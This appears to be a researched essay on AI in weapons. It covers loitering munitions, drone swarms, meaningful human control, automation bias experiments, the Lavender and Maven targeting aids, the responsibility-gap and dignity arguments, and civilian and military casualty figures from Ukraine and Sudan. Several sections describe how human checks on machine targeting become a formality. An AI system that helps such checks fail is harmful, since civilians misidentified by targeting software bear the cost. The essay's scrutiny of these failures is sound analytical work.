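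India buys Israeli attack drones and has begun making its own. During its four-day conflict with Pakistan in May 2025, it attacked Pakistani air defences with loitering munitions, and Pakistan claimed on 8 May to have shot down 25 Israeli-made Harops. The Indian army has ordered 480 Nagastra-1s, small Indian drones that a soldier can carry. The operator can cancel an attack and recover the drone by parachute, which few attack drones allow.

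South Korea bought Harpys around 2000 and about 200 Polish Warmates in 2024. The Warmate's operator finds the target by video. South Korea also hosted a summit in 2024 that ended with a written call for "appropriate human involvement" in the military use of AI. Like the Pentagon's wording, this is vague enough that a general could cite it to support human approval of every Warmate strike while still letting the Harpys attack automatically.

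### When many drones are a swarm

To count as a swarm, drones must share information with each other and use it to divide the work. If one drone detects a radar, for example, it signals the others, the nearest drone attacks, and the rest spread out to search the remaining ground. If the defenders shoot down the attacker, another drone takes its place without waiting for a person to reassign it. A hundred drones that each fly a preset route are a salvo, because they can't coordinate in this way.

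Losing a drone is therefore a good test of whether a group is a swarm, but few demonstrations include it. *Iran tests suicide drones* (Gambrell, 2021) describes footage from an Iranian drill in which four triangular drones flew in tight formation, which requires only that each drone keep to its own path and schedule. The drones in Iran's mass attacks on Israel also fail the test, since they flew to fixed coordinates.

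The best demonstrations that meet the definition involved unarmed drones. In October 2016 three American fighter jets released 103 Perdix drones, each small enough to hold in one hand. The Pentagon said they made decisions collectively and adjusted when drones joined or left the group. In 2022 researchers at Zhejiang University in China published experiments in which palm-sized quadcopters flew without guidance from an outside computer. In one, ten quadcopters flew through a bamboo forest, each working out its own route and sharing it with the others. In another, the group kept track of a person even when trees blocked some of their cameras.

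Armies' own displays are harder to judge. In 2020 a Chinese state company published video of a truck with 48 launch tubes firing drones in quick succession, but the video shows little beyond fast launching. India's army flew 75 drones in mock attacks at its 2021 Army Day parade, but the audience could not have told a rehearsed show from a real swarm. In January 2026 Chinese state television reported that one soldier could supervise more than 200 drones. One soldier could not steer that many individually, so software must have handled much of the control. It may have divided tasks among the drones or only kept them apart.

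Israel has the best-known claim to have used a swarm in combat outside Ukraine. According to Israeli press reports, a paratroop company flew groups of drones over Gaza in May 2021 to find rocket crews, and passed the locations to mortars and other weapons. The public accounts don't establish whether software divided the search between the drones, which would make them a swarm. Either way, they were used mainly to search. LUCAS can also swarm, according to DefenseScoop, but nobody has reported that capability being used in Iran.

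A swarm isn't necessarily an autonomous weapon. If an officer marks ten tanks and the software decides which drone hits which tank, people have still selected every target, so the attack is at step 2. It reaches step 3 or 4 if the drones are allowed to add an eleventh tank that they find along the way. In practice, the step may depend on the size of the swarm. One person can check ten proposed targets in a few minutes, but if 200 drones each propose one, checking them at 30 seconds per target takes an hour and 40 minutes. An army that buys a large swarm for its speed will be tempted to skip the check.

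### Exports and armed groups

Weapons that choose which radars to attack have been on the export market for decades. Israel sold one such weapon, the Harpy, to China, India, South Korea, Turkey and Chile. Most of today's drone trade is in weapons that people control more closely. Turkey has sold the TB2 to more than 30 countries, and Iran supplied Russia with Shaheds and helped it build a factory for them. Countries can also copy a design without buying it. American forces obtained a Shahed, took it apart and produced LUCAS, and any government with wreckage and an aircraft industry could do something similar.

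Armed groups get attack drones from a state that backs them, or build them from hobby parts. The Islamic State group dropped grenades from shop-bought quadcopters in Mosul in 2016 and 2017. Iran has supplied Hezbollah in Lebanon and the Houthis in Yemen with drones and designs. A Houthi drone killed a man in Tel Aviv in July 2024, and a Hezbollah drone killed four soldiers at an Israeli base that October. The Syrian rebels who overthrew Bashar al-Assad in late 2024 used homemade FPV drones. Sudan's army blamed the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group it is fighting, for long-range drone attacks on Port Sudan in May 2025.

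There is no public evidence that any armed group has used machine selection. The known attacks fit steps 1 and 2, in which either a pilot watches video or the drone flies to stored coordinates. The Houthi attacks on ships in the Red Sea are the hardest to classify, because a moving ship won't stay at the stored coordinates. Ship-tracking data, spotters and live video could explain those hits without any recognition software.

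Investigators could easily have missed a case, however. Few of the places where these groups fight have a forensic team like the one in Zaporizhzhia to examine a drone's software. Armed groups have less reason than an army to let software choose targets. Most of their opponents jam less heavily than Russia or Ukraine, so a pilot with a cheap video link can still find and hit a target. Better jamming would protect people from those pilots, but it would also give armed groups the same reason Russia and Ukraine had for adding guidance software.

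## Human control and responsibility

Governments on every side of the debate say people must stay in control of weapons, but someone can approve a strike without controlling much about it. In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" to exclude approvals that are only a formality. Most versions of the idea require a person to understand the weapon, know the place and the likely targets, have time to judge, be able to stop the attack, and answer for the result.

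### One operator and 30 drones

Suppose an army sends 30 attack drones over a wood beside a village, with enough battery left to search for five minutes. Each drone finds something that its software labels as a soldier or military vehicle and sends a picture to the same operator, who has ten seconds for each decision.

| Condition | What it requires | What this operator has |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Knowing what the software recognises and what it confuses | Good training, if someone has tested the software on tractors and woodcutters |
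| Knowledge of the place | Knowing who else is likely to be there | A briefing from that morning, which may be out of date |
| Time | Long enough to doubt the label and look again | Ten seconds, including the time it takes to make sense of a new picture |
| Ability to stop | A working link to the drone | A link until jamming starts |
| Answerability | Someone who could have prevented a mistake | Formal responsibility, though someone else assigned 30 drones to one person |

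An army can meet the first two conditions before launch. A commander who studies the wood and keeps the village out of the search area has real control, even if nobody looks at each target. Armies that want more autonomy tend to emphasise this kind of control.

A human operator needs enough time to judge a target. Ten seconds may be enough to recognise a tank in an open field, but not to work out whether a man among the trees is a soldier, a woodcutter or someone trying to surrender. If the target is a truck parked next to a house, the operator also has to judge how many people might be in the house.

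If the operator falls behind, drones that need approval run out of battery without attacking, while drones that the operator can only veto go ahead and attack. The first arrangement is step 2 on the working scale and the second is step 3, although the screen, the operator and the ten seconds per decision are the same. Sending ten drones instead of 30 would allow half a minute for each decision, but would sacrifice some of the speed that makes swarms attractive.

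Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, goes further in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* He calls the human in the loop "a nonsensical argument", because operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the AI.

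### Automation bias

Automation bias is the habit of relying too much on a machine's suggestions. It can lead people to act on a wrong suggestion, or to miss a danger because the machine gave no warning. The opposite mistake, rejecting good advice because it came from a machine, is called algorithm aversion.

Few experiments have tested soldiers. One of the most relevant, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft as their own side's or the enemy's from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done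 the same task in 2022 as part of a survey in nine countries.

In the easier trials, where people could check the answer for themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 8.3% of the trials with wrong advice and the public in 18.2%, according to the study's statistical model. The study's lower figures, 3.9% for the cadets and 9.0% for the public, appear to include trials in which the AI was right.

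The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and concludes that aversion to algorithms was much more common than overreliance on them. That figure is probably misleading. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer, and the number of trials suggests that they included trials in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. If so, someone who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer would count as averse.

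Both mistakes have killed people. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In 2003 an American Patriot battery's software mistook a British Tornado jet for an enemy missile. The crew fired, killing both airmen.

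### What laboratory tasks can show about soldiers

An experiment can show how advice changes people's decisions because the researchers know the right answer and choose the advice at random, neither of which is possible in combat. The West Point result is therefore good evidence that people with military training don't simply approve whatever a machine suggests.

The study is weaker evidence that the training caused the difference. The cadets had volunteered, were at a selective academy and may have tried harder. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, they got 77% right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance. The statistical model adjusted for this gap, but some of the public may have been clicking through the survey without much thought.

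*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies but not in four others. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The bias was much weaker in the three that tested experts on their own kind of work. The four studies that found no bias had also tested experts on suitable tasks. Laboratory studies may therefore exaggerate how readily a trained analyst accepts a machine's mistakes.

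There are also reasons to expect worse results in war. The AI in the West Point experiment was wrong half the time, which would make most people suspicious. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate. An analyst who has seen 50 good suggestions in a row may barely look at the next one. The cadets also gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, while the operator of the 30 drones sees a label from the start. Operators in war may also be exhausted, under fire or behind on a quota of targets, and the cadets were not.

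If the drones' software mislabelled three of its 30 targets on each mission and the operator accepted wrong labels as often as the cadets did, there would be about one mistaken strike every four missions. Without the operator, there would be three per mission. Even a hurried check can therefore prevent many mistakes, provided the picture shows that the label is wrong. The true benefit would probably be smaller, for the reasons above.

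### Lavender

A targeting aid can determine much of what an army attacks, even though it isn't itself a weapon. The best-known example is Lavender, which Israel has used in Gaza. A related tool, Habsora ("the Gospel"), suggests buildings as targets.

Human Rights Watch (2024) describes Lavender as software that scores each resident of Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Officers reportedly set the score above which someone can become a target. Human Rights Watch bases its account of the method partly on a February 2023 presentation by an Israeli intelligence officer, about either Lavender or a tool using the same technology. The software looks for patterns in data about known or suspected militants, then searches the rest of the population for people who fit them.

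Warning signs might include sharing a chat group with a suspect or repeatedly changing phones. But many civilians change phones in a war, and a fighter's relative or neighbour may be in the same chat group. The software is also trained without confirmed examples of civilians, because the rest of the population is unlabelled. Lowering the required score adds the people whose classification is least certain.

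In April 2024 +972 Magazine reported six Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender, a system that identified potential targets. Officers said they spent about 20 seconds approving a strike, often checking only that the target was a man, although they knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. An extract published by Longreads (2024) adds that early in the war the army did not require them to examine the underlying intelligence. Lavender reportedly identified up to 37,000 potential targets, according to Kirichenko (2025). At a 10% error rate, up to 3,700 of them would have been mistakes, though not everyone Lavender marked was attacked.

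Checking a target's sex would do almost nothing to correct these errors. It would save a woman whom the software had marked by mistake, but not a male teacher or police officer. Spending 10 minutes on that check instead of 20 seconds would not help the reviewing officer recognize that a target was a teacher. To catch the mistake, the officer would need to see why the software had marked the man and compare that with other evidence.

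The Israeli military (IDF) told the *Guardian* that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied using AI that tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. In a longer account, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says an analyst must independently examine every target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike. It also says neither tool can be the only basis for choosing a target.

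The denial is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation, which described machine learning "for finding new terrorists". Otherwise, both accounts could be true, because the IDF is describing its rules and the officers were describing what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) makes a similar point and argues that the checks after the machine's initial analysis are what matter.

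Neither side has published records showing how long that checking took. The officers were anonymous, and Fortune (2024) could not verify their accounts. Kahn and colleagues think the claim about seconds was "likely incorrect". Relying on later reporting by the *Washington Post*, they attribute the errors to how much uncertainty commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, some of the blame shifts from the analysts to those commanders.

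### Maven

The main American targeting aid is the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, it combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and other data on a single map. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around a possible target. A user can select the target, compare the aircraft or missiles available to attack it, and order the strike from the same screen. Language models also help users search the data and plan.

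In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September.

The system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, and 13,000 in 38 days. That is an average of about one target every 86 seconds on the first day and one every four minutes overall. Each decision could have taken longer, since many people worked at once and planners had probably chosen some targets long before. The Pentagon has not published how long each approval took.

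Admiral Cooper, the American commander, has confirmed using AI but said that people make the final decisions to strike, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In a briefing quoted in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), he argued that AI helps leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". The public figures support the claim about speed, but they don't show whether the decisions were smarter because they don't include a count of mistaken targets.

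On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence maps did not show that it had become a school. Klare reports that, according to a preliminary military assessment, the building had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate supervision. But officials told the *New York Times* that the cause was probably human error rather than new technology.

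These explanations are compatible. People failed to update the maps, and software that relies on an old map will repeat its mistakes. Human reviewers are supposed to catch such errors, for example by looking at recent pictures of the building. A targeting aid that produces targets faster than people can check them makes old errors more dangerous, even if it introduces no new ones.

An earlier strike shows a different problem, in which people misjudge something the software detected correctly. In 2019 American special forces raided the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State group. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published by the monitoring group Airwars, reports that Maven's software detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. Two farm labourers on their way home were killed, and their friend lost an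 arm. People wrongly treated the vehicle as a threat, but without the software's detection the three men might well have driven past unnoticed.

Airwars also studied Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven in December 2017, and found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm. American strikes and civilian deaths rose afterwards. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* notes that policy changes contributed, so the rise doesn't show that Maven caused the additional deaths.

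### The responsibility gap

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* that using autonomous weapons is wrong because nobody could fairly be blamed for what they do. The argument has five steps:

1. It is wrong to kill in war unless someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths.
2. The programmers aren't responsible if they warned the army about the weapon's limits and it then made a choice they couldn't predict.
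3. The commander isn't responsible either, because the order to use the weapon didn't determine whom it would attack.
4. The machine can't be responsible, because it can't suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. Nobody else is left, so armies should not use such weapons.

Most critics reject the third step. A commander can be responsible for using a weapon without knowing exactly whom it will hit. If its behaviour is predictable, the commander can foresee roughly what it will do. If it isn't, launching it near civilians is reckless, and the commander is responsible for that, just as someone who fires a rocket into a town is to blame even if the wind affects which house it hits.

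Sparrow anticipated this reply. He accepted that an army could treat the weapon like an inaccurate gun and make the commander bear the risk, but thought this would become less fair as machines made more decisions. He was writing about future machines that learn from experience and act for reasons of their own. Today's drones match camera images to categories they were trained on, so their mistakes are closer to a gun's inaccuracy than to a soldier's disobedience. The critics therefore seem to be right about the weapons that armies have now. In Zaporizhzhia, people chose to send a drone to a petrol station in a city, and they are responsible for the three deaths.

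A narrower legal gap remains because war crimes generally require intent, or at least recklessness. A commander who makes an honest mistake about the software may have committed no crime, even if many civilians die. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in *War Torts* (2016) that states should have to pay for such harm whether or not anyone is guilty. That would help the victims, but it wouldn't satisfy Sparrow, who wanted a person to answer for the deaths.

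Blame may also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. The operator of the 30 drones is an example. An investigation would find their approval in the log, but the officer who allowed ten seconds for each decision contributed more to the mistake.

Keeping a person in the loop makes it possible to hold someone accountable for an attack, but the military still has to be willing to do it. After the 2019 strike in Syria, it was clear that the ground commander had called in the attack, but the US military rejected the survivor's claim. It later opened a second review and never released the results.

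### The dignity argument

Another argument is that it is wrong for a machine to choose whom to kill, even if it never makes a mistake. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, put it before governments in a 2013 report and developed it in later work. Its premise is that every human life has a worth that others must recognise, even in war. To recognise that worth, a person has to consider whether to take a life before ending it. Software can't do this, because it only checks whether an image or signal matches a target profile. So when software selects a human target, nobody has considered that person's life, and the killing treats them as an object.

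In a related argument about targeting aids, Human Rights Watch says that reducing people to data points may make it easier to decide to harm them. It calls this "digital dehumanization". Mona Shtaya, a Middle East policy researcher, told +972 Magazine that such systems "turn Palestinians into numbers". Evidence could support or refute Human Rights Watch's claim, because it is about how armies behave. Heyns's argument doesn't depend on whether targeting aids have this effect.

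The usual objection is that ordinary weapons fail the same test. A gunner who shells a trench doesn't know who is in it, and a bomber crew rarely considers the people below as individuals, yet few would call artillery wrong for this reason. A defender of the argument can reply that the gunner at least decides that there are people in the trench and that it is right to kill them, whereas someone who releases a searching drone may not know whether it will find anyone. The difference is real, but it seems too small to explain why only a death caused by the drone would be an indignity.

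The argument also counts against some human decisions. An officer who approves a name in 20 seconds after checking only the target's sex has not seriously considered that person's life. If dignity requires such consideration, many strikes with a human in the loop do not meet that requirement.

The argument is most convincing as a reason to treat weapons that target people differently from weapons that target radars or missiles, and less convincing as a reason for a ban regardless of the consequences. If an autonomous weapon killed far fewer civilians than soldiers do, most of the people it might spare would presumably care more about surviving than about who made the decision.

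### Could machines obey the law better?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks armed robots could eventually commit fewer crimes in war than human soldiers do. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argued that soldiers commit many crimes out of fear, anger or a desire for revenge, and that robots feel none of these. A frightened soldier may shoot at a car that approaches a checkpoint too fast. A robot can wait until someone fires at it, because only a machine is at risk. It could also combine information from more sensors than a person can, and report crimes by the soldiers around it.

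Arkin's low opinion of human conduct had some basis. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, about a tenth of soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. Fewer than half agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect.

Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a program that checks each attack against the law of war and the army's own rules, and blocks any that would break them. The governor depends on the rest of the system to identify targets correctly. It can reliably forbid shooting at civilians, but if the camera software labels a farmer with a spade as a soldier with a rifle, the governor will allow the attack. He accepted that the technology wasn't ready, and supported a moratorium until robots could follow the law better than people.

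Remote control already provides some of the benefits Arkin describes, since a drone pilot several kilometres away has little reason to shoot out of fear. An army could also add a governor to a weapon that a person aims, so that it would fire only if the person decided to attack and the program allowed it. That would protect civilians from some human crimes without letting software choose any targets. Arkin's best argument for going further is that jamming or lack of time sometimes makes human control impossible.

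Drone attacks around Kherson, in southern Ukraine, show how little protection a human pilot may offer civilians. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian forces had been systematically attacking civilians there with drones since July 2024, killing roughly 150 (JURIST, *UN investigators*). The commission's evidence included more than 300 videos, more than 600 Telegram posts and 91 interviews (Kyiv Independent). Some attacks deliberately targeted ambulances (RFE/RL, *Russian Drone Attacks In Ukraine's Kherson Amount To War Crimes, Says UN*). A senior hospital worker quoted by Byline Times (2025) said the soldiers were "chasing and hunting civilians" who were going to work or walking their dogs.

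That October the commission extended its findings to an area stretching more than 300 km along the Dnipro river (UN News, *Russian army committing murder in Ukraine*, 2025). By then it had interviewed 226 people and located 247 incidents (Euromaidan Press, 2025). It concluded that the attacks were crimes against humanity, namely murder and forcible transfer of population. It also stressed that Russian forces used short-range drones, not long-range ones, to hunt civilians.

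The pilots had most of what meaningful human control requires. They presumably understood their drones, and they could watch their targets and turn away at any time, but no one would hold them to account. Human control can prevent mistakes, but it can't protect civilians from a pilot who wants to kill them or is ordered to.

The Kherson attacks don't support Arkin's conclusion, however. The pilots were not in a panic, and the commission found that the attacks were part of a coordinated state policy. An army with that policy would not install an ethical governor, or would program it to allow the attacks. Autonomous drones might make such a campaign easier, because they have no pilot who could refuse an order or testify later. The videos and Telegram posts also helped the commission prove what had happened, and a drone that sends nothing back would leave much less evidence.

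### Ukraine's argument from survival

Ukraine's case for battlefield AI is more urgent. Russia invaded the country, has more soldiers, jams Ukrainian drones and is testing its own autonomous weapons. If Ukraine limits itself to drones that a person controls until impact, more of its soldiers will die and it may lose the war. Hoskins dismisses the human in the loop, but he told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible".

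The argument is strong, because it would be unreasonable to expect a country under attack to give up an effective and lawful weapon that its enemy keeps. But the law of war binds a defending country and an aggressor equally. If the threat of defeat excused violations, any government could claim that excuse, and Russia already presents its invasion as self-defence.

Ukraine's defence ministry currently prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets, UNITED24 Media reports, although the country has no official policy specifically on autonomous weapons. The tests over Crimea appear to conflict with those rules, unless trials are exempt. Two Ukrainian drone pilots quoted by Kirichenko also want limits. One said that AI should help with targeting only after a person has identified the threat, and the other said that algorithms shouldn't be trusted with human lives.

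Terminal guidance already gives Ukraine much of the protection it needs against jamming, while a person still chooses each target. Letting software choose targets would help most against distant ones that pilots can't reach by radio, such as bombers parked at an airbase in Crimea, where a mistake is less likely to kill a civilian. It is harder to show that Ukraine needs this for drones that hunt people near the front, since fibre-optic cable and terminal guidance both work there.

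## The argument for nearer danger, and the deaths so far

People who think autonomous weapons are a nearer danger than frontier chatbots rarely set out their whole case in one place. Pieced together from several of them, the argument has five steps:

1. Weapons with machine targeting already kill people.
2. The harm will grow without any technical breakthrough.
3. The dangers of frontier chatbots will come later or are less certain.
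4. Little law restrains the weapons.
5. So the weapons deserve attention first.

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues make the fullest academic version of this argument in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), a paper for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They write that the risk from these weapons "requires fewer assumptions" about future technology than the risk from superintelligent AI, and call it a "nearer-future issue". Armies can build the weapons with software and modest chips that already exist.

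Their case hardly depends on the first step. In 2024 they thought that few countries had deployed such weapons, and only in small numbers, and they expected the weapons to take perhaps five to ten years to become central to war. They also assumed, for the sake of argument, that the weapons would kill no more civilians than ordinary forces do. They worry that governments will start more wars if fewer of their own soldiers die.

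Journalists have put more weight on present deaths. In September 2026, during a public row over whether AI might cause human extinction, the American socialist magazine *Jacobin* ran two articles on the harm AI already does. In *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic complained that people fixated on "hypothetical superintelligent AI agents" were forgetting this harm. *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026) is an interview with Robert Sparrow, the philosopher who proposed the responsibility gap. The interviewer, Nick French, wrote in his introduction that AI is "already killing human beings", citing the Zaporizhzhia strike and Israel's targeting software. In *Forget the Terminator*, Muir (2026) adds that AI weapons are arriving gradually, not in a sudden awakening as in films, and thinks this makes them far more dangerous.

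Sparrow, one of the best-known advocates of a ban, was more careful than his interviewer. He called the handover of targeting decisions to machines "the future of war" unless people band together to stop it. But he doubted that the Zaporizhzhia drone, the argument's best-documented example, was fully autonomous, because people had chosen both the petrol station and the kind of object to hit. He also pointed out that the Harpy had a similar ability long ago, and that an American anti-ship missile can pick the most valuable ship in a group by itself.

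Marcetic's argument also fits awkwardly with the claim that armed robots are the nearer danger, but for a different reason. He contrasts present harms with future ones, and he includes frontier chatbots in both. One of his main examples is a chatbot's false report about a Chinese ship's cargo, which nearly led American forces to board the ship.

### Three meanings of "nearer"

A danger can be nearer because it will arrive sooner, because it is more certain, or because it is already harming identifiable people. A danger can be nearer in one of these senses but not the others. A large earthquake on a known fault may be almost certain to happen eventually but unlikely this decade. A new drug may already have harmed a few named patients, but doctors may stop using it before it harms anyone else.

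Simmons-Edler and colleagues conflate certainty with timing when they write that the risk needs fewer assumptions and is "thus" nearer in time. Fewer assumptions make a forecast more certain, but they don't make it come true earlier. The paper does give separate evidence about timing, such as Chinese and Russian plans to begin automating much of their forces between 2028 and 2030.

French and Marcetic rely mostly on the third meaning. Three families in Zaporizhzhia have lost people who can be named, unlike any victims of a future superintelligence. This is a reasonable ground for concern, because people who are already suffering have a claim to help, and investigators can learn more from an actual attack than from a forecast.

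A danger can be nearer in all three senses without being greater. Suppose that one danger is already killing people and will certainly kill 1,000 next year, while another has a 1% chance of killing 10 million people in ten years' time. The first is nearer in every sense, but the second has an expected death toll of 100,000, a hundred times as high. This invented example shows that the fifth step doesn't follow from the other four without a further assumption, that the nearer danger should take priority. A proponent could defend that assumption by arguing that people can do more about a danger they can already observe, or that a treaty is easier to agree on while few armies depend on the weapons.

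### Civilian deaths in Ukraine and Sudan

The first step is the easiest to check against records, because the UN counts civilian casualties in Ukraine by type of weapon. *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026), from the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, gives the figures for October 2026.

| Weapon | Killed | Injured | Share of casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles and drones | 177 | 1,108 | 55% |
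| Short-range drones | 68 | 380 | 19% |
| Glide bombs | 92 | 331 | 18% |
| Everything else | 35 | 162 | 8% |
| Total | 372 | 1,981 | 100% |

Short-range drones, including FPV drones, killed fewer civilians than glide bombs did. On 2 November, bombs hit a school in Komyshuvakha, in south-eastern Ukraine, where people had gathered to collect aid. Ukrainian authorities put the death toll at 72, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks* (2026). The UN has so far confirmed that dozens of the dead were civilians. The attack may have killed as many civilians as short-range drones did in all of October.

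The full toll from drones is higher than 68, because the largest category combines missiles with long-range attack drones such as the Geran. If drones had caused every death in that category, they would have killed 245 civilians in October, about two thirds of the total. Casualties from short-range drones may also have been relatively low that month, because a local ceasefire probably reduced them in the Kherson region. In June, 89 civilians died and 588 were injured near the front, a monthly record, and short-range drones caused most or all of these casualties, according to UN News' *‘Hunted’ by drones* (2026).

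The number of deaths has risen steeply. From the full-scale invasion in February 2022 to April 2025, the UN counted at least 395 civilians killed and 2,635 injured by short-range drones, according to UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025). That is about ten deaths a month, so October's 68 was nearly seven times that average. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the recent increase, because the average includes the first months of the war, when neither army had many such drones.

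These are minimum figures, and they cover the Ukrainian side of the front much better than the Russian side. Russian authorities reported at least 149 deaths in October in Russia and the territory it occupies. The UN could not check most of these reports, and its verified total includes only 12 people killed in occupied territory. Ukrainian drones have probably killed more civilians than the UN has counted.

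Drones account for a much larger share of civilian deaths in Sudan, where the army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces since 2023. The UN confirmed that the war killed more than 2,230 civilians between January and October 2026 and that drones killed over 1,630 of them (73%), according to a press release in allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). In the first half of the year, monitors documented at least 39 drone strikes on markets and 16 on health facilities.

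A drone doesn't need recognition software to hit a market, because a market stays in the same place and is easy to see on video. There is no public evidence that software chose targets in Sudan, although few investigators can examine wreckage there. The drones have evidently killed large numbers of civilians with little or no AI.

According to NDTV, ACLED, a group that tracks armed conflicts, recorded at least 2,670 deaths from drones in Sudan in 2025, including fighters, a 600% increase on the year before. Drone attacks rose by only 81%, so the average attack killed nearly four times as many people. More powerful drones or more crowded targets would explain that better than smarter software, which would mainly help drones hit moving vehicles. By the UN's count, drones killed about 185 Sudanese civilians a month in the first half of 2026, but that fell to about 130 a month from July to October.

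### Do drones cause 70–80% of military casualties?

Far more soldiers than civilians die in drone attacks in Ukraine, and the usual estimate is that drones cause 70–80% of all military casualties. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the Constitution Protection Bureau, a Latvian intelligence service, applies that range to the killed and wounded of both armies but gives no source or method. Oleksiy Melnyk, a former Ukrainian defence official, gives the same range for Russian casualties in the Kyiv Independent's *A grim record?*. *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, an article about the fear of losing control of autonomous weapons, attributes the figure to unnamed commanders and gives it as an upper limit. These estimates may not be independent, since officials and analysts read the same reports.

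The best evidence comes from Russian military doctors, who interviewed about 6,000 wounded soldiers. More than 75% of those wounded while the front was static blamed drones, 20% blamed artillery and 4% blamed small arms, according to IStories' *Three Quarters of Russian Military Injuries in Positional Warfare Are From UAVs* (2025). The doctors had no obvious reason to exaggerate the success of Ukrainian drones. But they could interview only survivors, and the percentages leave out soldiers wounded during assaults, when rifles and artillery probably cause a larger share of wounds.

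Ukraine's claims about its drones imply that they caused about 58% or 80% of Russian losses in 2025, depending on the figure used for total losses. The defence minister said that drone pilots killed or seriously injured more than 240,000 Russian soldiers that year, according to the Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026). That is about 58% of the 416,550 total losses reported by Ukraine's commander-in-chief, as cited by Euromaidan Press. The Latvian report estimates that Russia had just over 25,000 soldiers killed or seriously wounded each month, or about 300,000 a year, and the drones' share of that total is about 80%. The second comparison is better because both numbers leave out light wounds, but it combines one side's claims with another country's estimate.

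The commander of Ukraine's drone forces told reporters that drones killed or wounded 156,735 Russians between December 2025 and April 2026. That is about 31,000 a month from drones alone, more than the Latvian estimate for all weapons a few months earlier. Russian losses may have risen, or Ukraine's counting system may include light wounds and sometimes count the same soldier twice.

Medical records don't show what share of Ukrainian wounds drones cause. Ukraine's chief military surgeon said in October 2025 that shrapnel caused 81.3% of wounds and bullets 18.7% (Batiuk 2025, *Chief surgeon of Ukrainian Armed Forces*). Shells and mines also produce shrapnel, so the shrapnel figure is closer to an upper limit on the drones' share than a measure of it. It makes higher estimates, such as the 90% that one battalion's chief medical officer gave the Kyiv Independent, doubtful for the army as a whole.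 *Pattern of blast injuries. A Systematic Review* found only a few studies of injuries from Ukraine, with little detail about the explosions that caused them.

Drones probably cause most military casualties in Ukraine, and three quarters is a reasonable guess for the periods between major assaults. This figure covers all drones, but writers often use it as if it were about AI. Euromaidan Press' *Drones rack up 70% of troop losses in the Ukraine war* has "AI's killing spree" in its headline, yet it also describes drones on fibre-optic cables, which need no AI because their pilots never lose contact.

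### Sorting the deaths by who chose the target

No army or monitoring group publishes casualties by level of autonomy, so any breakdown is rough. Most deaths from short-range drones belong at step 1, remote control. The UN found that drone operators had deliberately attacked people who were driving, cycling or walking, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia's short-range drone strikes cause over 3,000 civilian casualties in Ukraine*. In those attacks, a human operator chose the target.

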